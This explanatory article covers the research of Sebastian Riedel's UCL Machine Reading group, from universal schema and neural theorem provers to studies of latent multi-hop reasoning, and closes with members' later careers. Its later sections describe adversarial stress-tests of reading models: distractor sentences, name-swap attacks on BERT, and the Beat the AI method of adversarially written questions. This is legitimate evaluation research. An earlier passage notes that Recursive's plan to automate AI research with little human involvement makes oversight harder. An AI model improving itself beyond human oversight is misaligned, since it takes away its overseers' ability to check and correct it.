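# Sebastian Riedel's Machine Reading group at University College London and its influence

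## The group, its members and where they went

The Machine Reading group was part of the computer science department at University College London (UCL), and Sebastian Riedel led it through most of the 2010s. Machine reading means getting a computer to extract, combine and use the information in a text. Researchers usually test this by asking the computer questions, so much of the group's work looks like work on question answering. Two of its doctoral students later became well known outside the field. Patrick Lewis was first author on the 2020 paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model looks up documents and uses them to write its answer. Tim Rocktäschel co-founded Recursive, a company that aims to build AI that improves itself.

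Riedel studied engineering in Hamburg-Harburg and took his master's and doctorate at Edinburgh, according to his biography in City, University of London's *ML seminar, Wed 11 Apr, 2pm* (2018). He then worked at the University of Tokyo and, as a postdoc with Andrew McCallum, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. By 2013 he was at UCL, where he started as a lecturer, was a reader (a senior rank below professor) by 2018, and later became a professor. His entry in the bibliographic database dblp, *Sebastian Riedel 0001*, lists Google DeepMind as his current employer and Facebook as a former one.

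### Turning text into facts

For a long time, the standard way to answer questions from text was to first translate the text into a knowledge base, a store of facts in a fixed form such as bornIn(Tesla, Smiljan). Riedel illustrated this in a 2018 talk, *Machine Reading and Reasoning with Neural Program Interpreters*, with a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla. In the passage, two of Tesla's uncles raise the money in January 1880 for him to leave Gospić for Prague. A program turns this into movedTo(Tesla, Prague), and the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" can then be answered by looking up that fact.

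According to Riedel's slides, the strengths of this method are that people can reuse the stored facts, inspect them and reason over them. However, the translation misses details, makes errors and takes a lot of engineering. In the Tesla example, for example, the stored fact leaves out the year.

Somebody also has to decide in advance which relations the store may contain. Freebase, a very large public knowledge base of the time, had no relation for one person criticising another, so no program could record such a fact there, even if a newspaper reported it clearly. An alternative called open information extraction avoids this problem by using the phrases in the text as the relations. It might store that Ferguson is "historian at" Harvard, but it cannot infer "professor at" from this because it treats the two phrases as unrelated strings.

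### Universal schema

The group started from the idea of putting relations from a database such as Freebase and phrases found in text into one table. *Relation Extraction with Matrix Factorization and Universal Schemas* (2013), by Riedel, Yao and colleagues, proposed a table with a row for every pair of entities and a column for every database relation or phrase. A cell holds a 1 if the database or the text contains that fact, and nearly all cells are empty. Universal schema is the method of learning to fill in the empty cells.

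It does this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, entity or relation, learned so that similar things get similar numbers. Each column *r* gets a list *a_r* and each row gets a list *v_pair* of the same length. The score of a cell is

σ(*a_r* · *v_pair*), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The 2013 experiments used lists of 100 numbers, but this example uses lists of two, with invented values. Suppose training has produced (2, 2) for "historian at", (2, 0) for "professor at", and the rows below.

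| Entity pair | Its embedding | "historian at" | "professor at" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson, Harvard | (1.5, 1) | in the text; score 0.99 | empty; score 0.95 |
| A physicist, her university | (1.5, −2.5) | empty; score 0.12 | in the text; score 0.95 |

For Ferguson and "professor at", the sum is 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 1 = 3, and σ(3) is about 0.95, so the model predicts with high confidence that the missing relation holds. For the physicist and "historian at", the sum is 3 − 5 = −2, and σ(−2) is about 0.12. The model therefore infers "professor at" from "historian at", but not the reverse. This mattered to Riedel and colleagues because earlier clustering methods treated all phrases in a cluster as synonyms, even though "worked at" does not imply "scientist at".

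The table contains true facts and blanks but no facts marked false, so a model trained only to give observed facts a high score will learn to score everything as true. Riedel and colleagues borrowed a solution from product recommendation, where a shop has records of what customers bought but not of what they dislike. The training program takes an observed fact, say Ferguson and "historian at", draws a random pair that has never occurred with "historian at", and adjusts the numbers to raise log σ(*s*₊ − *s*₋), where *s*₊ and *s*₋ are the dot products for the observed and random pairs. Because training only requires the observed fact to score higher than the random one, the scores are more reliable as a ranking than as probabilities.

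Riedel and colleagues tested the model on *New York Times* articles and Freebase, training on articles from after 2000 and testing on articles from the 1990s, with about 4,000 text phrases as columns. Each system ranked entity pairs for 19 Freebase relations, and the researchers judged the top answers by hand. They scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is 1 if every true pair ranks above every false one. With relations weighted by their number of true facts, the full model scored 0.69, against 0.57 for the best earlier system. The formula above scored 0.66 alone. The rest came from two additions, one that learns direct correlations between columns and one that learns which types of entity a relation accepts.

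The gain varied by relation. The full model scored 0.79 against 0.70 on which company a person works for, but only 0.21 on nationality, where an older system with clustered phrases scored 0.40. Ten of the 19 relations had four or fewer true facts in the judged pool, so their individual scores are close to noise and the weighted average is more reliable.

The results for text phrases were more novel. On "X criticizes Y", which Freebase lacked, the embedding model scored 0.60 and a plain classifier scored 0.09, though there were only nine true facts. On "scientist at", the scores were 0.84 and 0.25. The table could therefore be used to answer questions that no database designer had planned for.

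Universal schema could not easily chain facts. In his 2015 slides *Embedding Probabilistic Logic for Machine Reading*, Riedel posed the question "Who works in London and is interested in NLP?" (natural language processing) and used his own job as the example text. Answering it requires knowing that a lecturer at UCL works for UCL, which universal schema can learn, and combining that with the fact that UCL is in London. The two facts are in different rows, and the pair (Riedel, London) may have no row. In much of its later work, the group tried to restore this kind of step while keeping embeddings.

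### How the group worked

An early trace of the group is *Low-dimensional Embeddings of Logic* (Rocktäschel, Bosnjak and colleagues, 2014), a set of workshop slides from June 2014 headed "Machine Reading". The slides discuss an embedding model that wrongly classes the kagu, a bird, as a mammal. Rocktäschel and colleagues wanted to correct such a model by giving it a rule, that nothing with feathers is a mammal, instead of the usual remedy of more training examples. Four years later the group entered a public competition in automated fact-checking under its own name, and its system, described in *UCL Machine Reading Group* (Yoneda, Mitchell and colleagues, 2018), came second.

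According to the City seminar page, Riedel held an Allen Distinguished Investigator award, which is funded by the foundation of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Rocktäschel had a doctoral scholarship from Microsoft Research and later a fellowship from Google. Universal schema drew largely on American funds, including grants from the defence research agency DARPA, because three of its four authors were at Massachusetts.

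The best snapshot of the group's membership is the author list of a software paper, *Jack the Reader* (Weissenborn, Minervini and colleagues, 2018). Its eleven names are roughly the people who worked together, though only six were then at UCL: Pasquale Minervini, Johannes Welbl, Matko Bošnjak, Jeff Mitchell, Pontus Stenetorp and Riedel. Rocktäschel had already left for Oxford and Isabelle Augenstein for Copenhagen, while Dirk Weissenborn, Tim Dettmers and Thomas Demeester worked at institutes in Germany, Switzerland and Belgium.

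The software also gives a good idea of what these people thought they had in common. It represents three tasks in the same form, as a question, some supporting text and a set of possible answers. Question answering already has this form. When the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the second sentence is the question and the answers are "entails", "contradicts" and "neutral". When it is to fill a gap in a knowledge base, the question is a triple such as (London, capitalOf, UK) and the answers are "true" and "false". A student working on logic could therefore share code with one working on newspaper articles.

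From 2017 the group overlapped with a start-up, Bloomsbury AI, where Riedel was head of research while he ran the lab. *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, by Rocktäschel and Riedel, lists both affiliations under Riedel's name. In his 2018 talk, Riedel credited three collaborators at the company, Max Bartolo, Marzieh Saeidi and Guillaume Bouchard. Some of the talk's examples look commercial, such as an employee asking whether the staff rules allow accepting courtside basketball tickets and a programmer asking which function archives an item. In the summer of 2018 Facebook hired the Bloomsbury AI team, and Riedel joined Facebook AI Research, the company's basic research laboratory, while remaining affiliated with UCL.

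This created a second overlap, which shaped Lewis's doctorate. According to the author's note to a paper by Lewis (2021), he divided his time between UCL and Facebook AI Research, with Riedel and Stenetorp as supervisors. Work on very large language models needed more computing power than a university group usually had, so the arrangement plausibly made some of his projects possible.

### The members

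Rocktäschel, Welbl and Bošnjak were doctoral students before Lewis. Rocktäschel's thesis, *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing*, is from 2017, and Welbl's, *Training datasets for machine reading comprehension and their limitations*, is from 2020. Bošnjak's is *On differentiable interpreters*, which dblp dates to 2021. The last column of the table gives the latest year for which each person's position is certain, and some people may have moved since.

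| Member | Role at UCL | Main project there | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Rocktäschel | Doctoral student | Joining logic and embeddings, including neural theorem provers | Co-founder of Recursive and professor at UCL (2026) |
| Pontus Stenetorp | Postdoc, later faculty | Questions that need several documents; supervising | UCL (2021) |
| Isabelle Augenstein | Postdoc | Detecting whether a text is for or against something | University of Copenhagen (2018) |
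| Johannes Welbl | Doctoral student | Data sets of multi-hop questions, which require combining two or more facts | Google DeepMind (2021) |
| Patrick Lewis | Doctoral student, shared with Facebook | RAG | Director of machine learning at Cohere (2024) |
| Max Bartolo | Doctoral student | Beat the AI, a test of questions written to defeat a model | Cohere (2024) |
| Pasquale Minervini | Postdoc | Embeddings of knowledge bases; faster theorem provers | University of Edinburgh (2022) |
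| Matko Bošnjak | Doctoral student | A trainable interpreter for the programming language Forth | Google DeepMind (2021) |

Most of these people kept writing papers together after they stopped working in the same place. They are split fairly evenly between universities and companies, and Rocktäschel works in both.

Others had looser or later ties to the group. Andreas Vlachos was a postdoc there with Riedel and is now a professor at Cambridge, according to his university page. Tim Dettmers worked with Minervini, Stenetorp and Riedel on a method for embedding knowledge bases while affiliated with an institution in Lugano. Yuxiang Wu wrote several papers with those three, including a 2022 paper, listed by dblp, on giving a language model an efficient external memory. Yihong Chen and Sohee Yang are later UCL doctoral students who published with Riedel when he was already working in industry.

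### What former members have said about advanced AI

Rocktäschel has the highest public profile of the group's members. After Oxford he worked at Meta AI and Google DeepMind, returned to UCL as a professor, and turned to open-endedness, the study of systems that keep producing new things without a fixed goal. He then founded Recursive with Richard Socher, its chief executive and a former chief scientist of Salesforce. Pratty (2026) reported in *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m* that the company was four months old and had about 20 staff in April 2026.

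Recursive's stated aim is AI that carries out AI research and so improves itself, with other sciences to follow. The launch announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, calls this the "fastest path to superintelligence". Rocktäschel explains the motive with the novelist Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows so fast that people can no longer keep up with it or fit it together. This has some continuity with the work of a group that built machines to read, but the method comes from Rocktäschel's later work, and calling Recursive a product of machine reading would be a stretch.

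According to Pratty, the first reports were that the company had raised $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion. By its launch in May it had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, as GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* confirms. GV, Google's venture arm, led the round with the firm Greycroft. The two valuations agree if the earlier one excludes the new money. In July the company signed a multi-year contract worth $410 million, about 63% of what it had raised, to run its research system on Amazon's cloud, according to Amazon's *Recursive Signs $410 Million Multi-Year Collaboration with AWS to Scale Self-Improving AI* (2026). In the same release Socher said the system "can outperform years of human optimization", and predicted that the advantage would compound as the research loops run autonomously.

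The company has said little publicly about safety. Chowdhry (2026), in *Recursive*, summarises its mission as systems that run experiments "to safely improve themselves". This is a statement of intent made at the company's launch, and it gives an outsider little to assess. The plan to automate research with less human involvement also makes oversight harder, so it matters a lot what the company means by "safely".

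In TIME's *Patrick Lewis* (2024), Lewis discusses whether people can check a model's output and describes his work at Cohere on systems that cite the outside sources they use. He hopes that one day "the entire world could be with footnotes".

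## Reasoning with soft logical rules, and inside language models

Universal schema could not easily chain facts. Logic programs have done this since the 1970s, but they only match identical symbols, so a rule about grandfatherOf cannot be used to answer a question about grandpaOf. The neural theorem prover, which Rocktäschel and Riedel introduced in 2017, keeps the search method of a logic program but matches symbols by the similarity of their embeddings. It proves facts such as who is whose grandfather, and Rocktäschel and Riedel mentioned mathematical theorems only as a future application.

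### How the prover works

The prover uses backward chaining, the search method of the programming language Prolog. It starts from the statement to prove, called the goal, and works back towards known facts. It compares the goal with every fact in the knowledge base and with the conclusion of every rule. When it applies a rule, the rule's conditions become new goals, and the prover repeats the search for each, up to a fixed depth.

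Suppose the knowledge base holds two facts, fatherOf(Abe, Homer) and parentOf(Homer, Bart), and one rule:

grandfatherOf(X, Y) if fatherOf(X, Z) and parentOf(Z, Y).

X, Y and Z are variables that can stand for anyone. The goal is grandpaOf(Abe, Bart). Prolog would fail immediately, because no fact or rule contains grandpaOf. The neural prover instead gives any two symbols a similarity of e^(−d), where d is the distance between their embeddings. Identical symbols have a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as the distance grows. With invented distances, the proof goes like this:

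1. The prover compares the goal with the rule's conclusion. If grandpaOf and grandfatherOf are 0.1 apart, their similarity is e^(−0.1), or about 0.90. X becomes Abe and Y becomes Bart, and filling in a variable costs nothing.
2. The first condition is now fatherOf(Abe, Z). It matches fatherOf(Abe, Homer) with a similarity of 1, so Z becomes Homer.
3. The second condition is now parentOf(Homer, Bart), which is a stored fact, so the similarity is again 1.

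A proof's score is the similarity of its weakest match, here 0.90. The prover also scores much worse proofs, such as one that matches the goal directly with the fact fatherOf(Abe, Homer). If the similarity is 0.30 between grandpaOf and fatherOf and 0.22 between Bart and Homer, this proof scores 0.22. The goal gets the score of its best proof, 0.90.

Every step is arithmetic on embeddings, so a training program can calculate how a small change to each number would change the final score. It can then use gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting the numbers in the direction that reduces the error. The program hides a known fact and adjusts the embeddings so that the other facts and rules prove it with a score near 1. It also makes up false facts by swapping in random entities, and pushes their scores towards 0. If the score is *p*, the error is −log *p* for a known fact and −log(1 − *p*) for a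 made-up one.

The prover can learn rules in the same way. A researcher supplies only the shape of a rule, such as "r(X, Y) if s(X, Z) and t(Z, Y)", where r, s and t are unknown relations with their own embeddings. Training adjusts these embeddings to help prove true facts. Replacing each unknown relation with the nearest known one then gives a readable rule. From a knowledge base about countries, the prover learned that if X is located in Z and Z is located in Y, then X is located in Y.

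### The comparison with ComplEx, and a correction

Rocktäschel and Riedel compared the prover with ComplEx, a link predictor that Welbl and Riedel had helped develop. A link predictor scores each possible fact directly from embeddings, without chaining. They tested both on four small knowledge bases: Countries, Nations (political relations between 14 states), Kinship (family terms of the Alyawarra people of central Australia) and UMLS (biomedical concepts). For the last three, the main measure was mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the true fact in a list of alternatives. A perfect system scores 1.

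The plain prover did not do particularly well. Only the best proof of each goal affects the embeddings in training, and when the embeddings are still random, the best proof is mostly noise. Rocktäschel and Riedel therefore trained a second version jointly with ComplEx, using one set of embeddings for both. They reported that it beat ComplEx on three of the four knowledge bases, but this depends on the measure. By mean reciprocal rank, the joint version led on UMLS (0.93 to 0.89) and was slightly behind on Kinship (0.80 to 0.81) and Nations (0.74 to 0.75). On Kinship, however, it ranked the true fact first more often, in 76% of cases against 70%.

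These scores also turned out to be wrong. In a footnote to *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language*, Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues (2019) reported that an error in the 2017 evaluation had inflated the results. They corrected the plain prover's score on Kinship from 0.60 to 0.35. They gave no corrected scores for the joint version, so the claim that it beat ComplEx is hard to rely on outside Countries, where the plain prover's scores did not change.

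### Making the search smaller

The larger problem was scale. The example above has six complete proofs. Two match the goal directly with a fact, and four use the rule, because each of its two conditions can match either fact. With *n* facts, there are *n* + *n*² proofs. Freebase had more than 637 million facts, so a single such rule would produce about 4 × 10¹⁷ proofs for one goal. Prolog avoids most of this work by abandoning a proof as soon as two symbols differ, but in the neural prover any two symbols match at least a little. Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues (2018) noted in *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale* that the search becomes infeasible even for small knowledge bases.

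Their solution, which they developed fully in the 2019 paper, was a greedy prover that considers only the most promising facts and rules. The best-matching fact is the one whose embedding is nearest to the goal's, and fast search software can find it without building a proof for each of the others. The prover also expands only the rules whose conclusions are nearest to the goal. This heuristic could miss a good proof that starts with a mediocre match.

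The greedy prover was several orders of magnitude faster, and Minervini and colleagues could run it on a part of Freebase with about 92,000 facts. On test facts that follow from logical rules, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.98, against 0.89 for ComplEx. On the remaining test facts, it scored 0.31 and ComplEx scored 0.33. The prover was better only on the facts that could be reached by chaining, which is good evidence that chaining produced the gain. Like universal schema, the greedy prover could also use phrases from text as relations, which it represented by averaging the embeddings of their words. One of the rules it learned combined "is a neighboring state to" with "is located in".

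In *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, Minervini, Riedel and colleagues (2020) instead trained the prover to choose its rules. In this conditional prover, a small network takes the embedding of the goal's relation and produces the relations of a suitable rule. For grandfatherOf, it might produce fatherOf and parentOf. On the Nations dataset, the conditional prover needed two rules per goal, whereas the 2017 prover went through sixty.

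Minervini and colleagues tested the conditional prover mainly on CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships. They trained it on puzzles with two to four links between relatives and tested it on puzzles with up to ten. Most other neural networks became much less accurate as the number of links grew. The conditional prover had the best results of the systems compared, although the LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, also did surprisingly well.

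The table compares the provers on the original four knowledge bases. The figures are mean reciprocal ranks, except for Countries, where they are areas under the precision-recall curve (1 is again perfect). The hardest Countries task is to work out a country's region from the neighbours of its neighbours.

| Knowledge base | ComplEx, 2017 figure | Plain prover, 2017 figure | Plain prover, corrected | Greedy prover, better version | Conditional prover |
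|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Nations | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| UMLS | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Countries, hardest task | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Both successors were far better than the original on Countries and Kinship. ComplEx still has the highest figures on Kinship, Nations and UMLS, but the faulty evaluation may have inflated those too.

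Bošnjak applied the same idea to programs in *Programming with a Differentiable Forth Interpreter* (2016). A programmer writes part of a program, such as the loops of a sorting routine, in the simple language Forth and leaves gaps for the steps that are hard to specify. Because the interpreter is trainable, gradient descent can fill these gaps from input-output examples.

Some researchers continued to develop these provers. *Neural Theorem Provers Delineating Search Area Using RNN* (2022), for example, builds on both the 2017 prover and the conditional one. However, large language models soon became the usual tool for answering questions that need reasoning. They accept ordinary text, while the conditional prover needed the family relationships in CLUTRR as a labelled graph, and Minervini and colleagues left reading them from free text as an open problem. The change reduced transparency,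 because a prover returns the facts and rules behind its answer, while a language model may reach its answer without any chaining.

### Looking for two steps inside a language model

Riedel returned to chaining in his work with Sohee Yang, a doctoral student at UCL. They asked whether language models have learned latent reasoning, which is combining facts internally without writing out the steps. This matters in practice because if a model stores "Stevie Wonder's mother" and "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'" as two separate facts, correcting one will leave the other wrong. Latent reasoning is also harder for people to monitor than written reasoning.

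In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". A person would complete this in two hops, first identifying the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recalling his mother, Lula. A model might answer correctly without taking both steps, so the researchers examined its internal states. They tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 on 45,595 prompts of 52 types.

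A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. The model normally uses only the last layer's list to predict the next word. For the first hop, the researchers took an earlier layer's list at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and put it through the same prediction step. The probability of the first piece of "Stevie Wonder" shows how strongly the model recalls him at that point. They compared it with the probability after a prompt about someone else, such as the singer of "Thriller". If the model made no use of the description, the "Superstition" prompt should give the higher probability only half the time.

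To test the second hop, they changed the internal list slightly in the direction that strengthens the recall of Stevie Wonder, then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions should move closer if the model uses the recalled name to find the mother. By chance, this would again happen 50% of the time.

| Test, at the best layer | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
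|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, compared with a different song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, compared with a different relation to the song | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The evidence for the first hop is fairly strong and grows with model size, while the evidence for the second is weaker and does not grow. With a different song as the comparison, the smallest model passed both tests on 46% of prompts, where chance is 25%. That is almost exactly the product of its pass rates on the separate tests, 71% and 64%, so passing the first test seems to make passing the second little or no more likely. This gives some reason to doubt that the two hops usually form one connected process.

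The results varied widely between types of prompt. In 12 of the 52 types, the largest model passed both tests on more than 64% of prompts. Yang and colleagues note that they examined one layer at a time, so they may have missed reasoning spread over several layers.

### Ruling out shortcuts

The 2024 study measured internal changes and did not check whether the model's answers were right. Checking answers has its own difficulty, because a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year the actress Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, because she was born in 1984 and the Games were in Los Angeles. But a model could give this answer because "Scarlett Johansson"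 and "United States" often occur together in its training text.

The researchers built a test called SOCRATES to exclude such shortcuts. They started with pairs of facts from the public knowledge base Wikidata and discarded a question if the names of its subject and its answer occurred together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. They also discarded questions whose intermediate answer is easy to guess from a name, such as the country of the University of Washington. This left 7,232 questions.

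The researchers also excluded questions separately for each model. They dropped a question if the model still answered correctly when they replaced the name with "the person", since this suggests a guess, or if the model wrote down the intermediate answer first. The final score, latent composability, is the share of correct answers among the remaining questions for which the model knew both single facts.

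The results varied greatly with the kind of intermediate answer. When it was a country, as in naming the national anthem of the country where a university is located, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.6%. When it was a year, they scored 5.7% and 6.7%. Their overall scores were about 8%, but this mostly reflects the mix of questions, since 6,975 of the 7,232 had a year as the intermediate answer and 166 had a country. The figure of about 80% for countries therefore comes from a small sample, though it held up when the researchers used Google to exclude names that occur together anywhere on the indexed web.

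Nobody knows for certain why countries are so much easier. Yang and colleagues offer what they call an untested hypothesis, that training text more often presents facts about countries together or already combined, which would give models practice at combining them. They did find that a smaller model, Mistral 7B, forms a recognisable internal representation of the intermediate answer more often for countries than for years, which suggests that the first hop itself often fails with years.

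Models did far better when they could write out their steps. GPT-4o's composability rose from 7.6% to 92.8%, and the type of intermediate answer mattered much less. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step only internally did not help, and it scored 6.1%. Writing "1984" seems to help because the model can then process the year as part of its input, as if someone had asked about 1984 directly.

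The researchers also found a small piece of direct evidence that models can learn latent reasoning on their own. The entire training text of the open model OLMo 7B is available, so they could confirm that certain pairs of names never occurred together in it. Of 110 suitable questions, the model answered 13 correctly at some point in training, and for 12 of these it had learned both single facts first.

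Later work has concentrated on why the second hop fails. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), studies of models' internals have found that a model often retrieves the intermediate answer correctly but does not use it in its higher layers. This fits the pattern in LLaMA-2. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the assumption, common in this research, that the first hop happens in earlier layers and the second in later ones. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) examines whether the way developers pack documents together for training affects multi-hop reasoning. The SOCRATES scores are for models from 2024. Current models are much more capable in general, but how much of the gap between countries and years they have closed is still an open question.

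### Recovering from bad reasoning

If models reason much better in writing, it matters whether they can notice and correct a bad line of reasoning. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, often produce phrases like "wait, let me check". In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how well this checking works. Riedel was only an adviser on the paper.

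The researchers prepared four kinds of unhelpful reasoning for questions in mathematics, science and programming: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, and a wrong solution to the right question. For example, if the original question was to find the value of a polynomial at 8, the altered question might be to find its value at 6. The main models were five versions of DeepSeek's R1-Distill, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

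In the first experiment, the models only had to judge whether a piece of reasoning was helpful. They were good at this, and the larger ones almost always recognised reasoning about an unrelated question. But they were poor at recognising wrong solutions, which is less surprising because that requires checking the work.

In the second experiment, the researchers inserted the same text at the start of the model's own reasoning and let the model continue. Every kind of unhelpful text reduced accuracy, by up to 92% of its original value. Larger models were no more resistant, and when the inserted text was the first tenth of unrelated reasoning, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

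Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures after such short insertions. In 28, the model continued in the style of the unrelated text. In 29, it stopped at least once to re-examine its work, but only checked steps within the wrong problem, without detecting that the problem itself was wrong. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the inserted text helped most with wrong solutions and altered questions, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level.

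The first experiment was easier than the second, because the researchers told the model what kind of fault to look for. The inserted text was also artificial, and a model may rarely go so far off track by itself. The researchers could not test the leading commercial models of the time in this way, because the companies did not give users access to the models' reasoning. The results therefore apply to open models of early 2025 and may not hold for the much stronger reasoning models of 2026.

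## Tests that catch reading systems taking shortcuts

A system that answers questions about a text can score well by exploiting patterns in the test while ignoring much of the text or even the question. The group began working on this problem in 2017, when the systems were simpler and the shortcuts cruder. SOCRATES leaves out questions that a language model could answer by a shortcut.

A Stanford experiment showed how serious the problem of shortcuts was. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which each question comes with a Wikipedia passage and the answer is a phrase from that passage. They inserted a distracting sentence that did not change the right answer and would not mislead a person, and the average F1 score of sixteen published systems fell from 75% to 36%.

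F1 measures the word overlap between a system's answer and a reference answer. If P is the share of the system's words that are in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that are in the system's answer, then F1 = 2PR / (P + R). For the reference "New York" and the answer "New York City", P is 2/3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Exact match is stricter and scores this answer 0.

### Patterns in the data

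*Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2017) introduced a set of multi-hop questions called WikiHop. One question asks which country the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai are in. The article about the gardens mentions Mumbai but not the country, and a second article places Mumbai in India. A third, about the Arabian Sea, supplies wrong options such as Pakistan and Iran. A program produced the questions by taking facts from Wikidata and following links between Wikipedia articles.

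This procedure left strong clues. If the article about London was among the documents, for example, the answer was usually the United Kingdom, whatever the question was. Welbl and colleagues measured the problem with a program that did not use the question. It counted how often each document had appeared with each correct answer in training, then picked the option with the highest count. It got 74.6% of the questions right.

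The researchers therefore counted how often each document appeared in a question with a given correct answer. If a pair occurred more than 20 times, they discarded every question that contained the document and had that answer among its options. They also limited how often any one answer could appear. These changes cut the training set from 527,773 questions to 43,738 and lowered the question-blind program's accuracy to 36.7%. The program still did far better than random guessing (11.5%) and better than one of the two neural reading systems they tested (25.7%).

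Hiding the names by replacing each option with a random placeholder, such as "MASK7", worked better. The question-blind program's accuracy fell to 7.4%, while that of BiDAF, the better reading system, rose from 42.9% to 54.5%. BiDAF then lost about ten points when the researchers removed the documents that mentioned none of the options, which suggests that it did combine information from several documents. Still, people who checked a sample of questions whose answers the documents supported judged that 44% needed only one document.

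Researchers still use WikiHop. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) tests language models on the version with the names visible. Current models were probably trained on the Wikipedia articles, so a correct answer is weaker evidence of multi-hop reading than it was in 2017.

Other popular tests had a simpler flaw, in that some of their questions were reworded training questions. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2021), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined three sets of factual questions: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The makers of these datasets had split the questions at random into training and test sets and made sure that no question was in both. But one test set contained "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", and its training set contained "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

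To find out how common this was, the researchers took 1,000 test questions from each dataset and compared each by hand with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers. About 30% had a near-duplicate in the training set, and most of these pairs differed by only a word or two. The table shows how these duplicates affected exact-match scores on Natural Questions.

| System | All questions | Question repeated from training | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
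|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder, which looks up 100 documents | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| RAG | 44.5% | 70.7% | 34.9% | 24.8% |
| T5, a large model without lookup | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| BART, a smaller model without lookup | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

Across datasets, systems scored an average of 61 points higher on repeated questions than on non-repeated ones. The differences between systems matter more than this average, because BART could do almost nothing except recall its training answers, while the best system still answered a third of the new questions. Copying the answer to the most similar training question also beat BART on TriviaQA, though not on WebQuestions. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap. Lewis and colleagues noted that common answers, such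 as countries and public figures, are rarer among the non-repeated questions, which may make those questions harder for that reason too.

### Changing the question

Even with clean data, a system may not use the question. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* by changing questions in ways that should change the answer, then looking for cases where the system gave the same answer anyway. Jia and Liang had earlier changed the text in ways that should not affect the answer.

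One of their passages describes how the Spanish attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the attack, Google's language model BERT answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When the question was about Robert Oppenheimer instead of Fort Caroline, BERT gave the same answer with 99% probability.

A search program found such questions by swapping names for others of the same type, such as one place for another. It kept the most promising changes and altered them again, up to six times. An attack counted only if the model became more confident in its original answer, that is, if

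P(original answer | changed question) > P(original answer | original question).

The researchers trained BERT on a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, so it learned to decline when the passage held no answer. The search succeeded on 55% of the questions that BERT did not decline from the start. In a sample of 100 successful attacks, 84 were valid, while in the others the changed question was faulty or still had the same answer. Swapping ordinary words instead of names succeeded up to 95% of the time, but only about half of those attacks were valid. RoBERTa, a better-trained successor to BERT, was vulnerable to name swaps on 35% of questions.

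The researchers added randomly changed questions, labelled as unanswerable, to the training data and retrained BERT, which cut the success rate of the attacks from 55% to 19%. BERT's overall F1 stayed at 76.5%, but its F1 on answerable questions fell from 77% to 72%, while its accuracy on unanswerable ones rose from 76% to 81%. Retraining had therefore partly just made BERT more likely to treat any question as unanswerable.

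The researchers also trained a smaller BERT on passages that contained only one number, so that it could answer any "how many" question by picking out the number. When they tested it on passages with several numbers, adding the changed questions to training raised F1 from 48% to 59%. This gain, which caution does not explain, suggests that the model had learned to use more of the question.

### Beat the AI

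A search program can only make the kinds of change its designers thought of, but people can find weaknesses that nobody has listed, especially if they see the system's answers as they work. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues studied this method, called model-in-the-loop annotation, systematically in *Beat the AI* (2020). Others had used it before, but Bartolo and colleagues wanted to know whether questions written to defeat one model would still be useful when a better model came along.

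Their procedure had four steps:

1. A paid worker reads a Wikipedia passage, writes a question and highlights the answer.
2. The model answers the question immediately.
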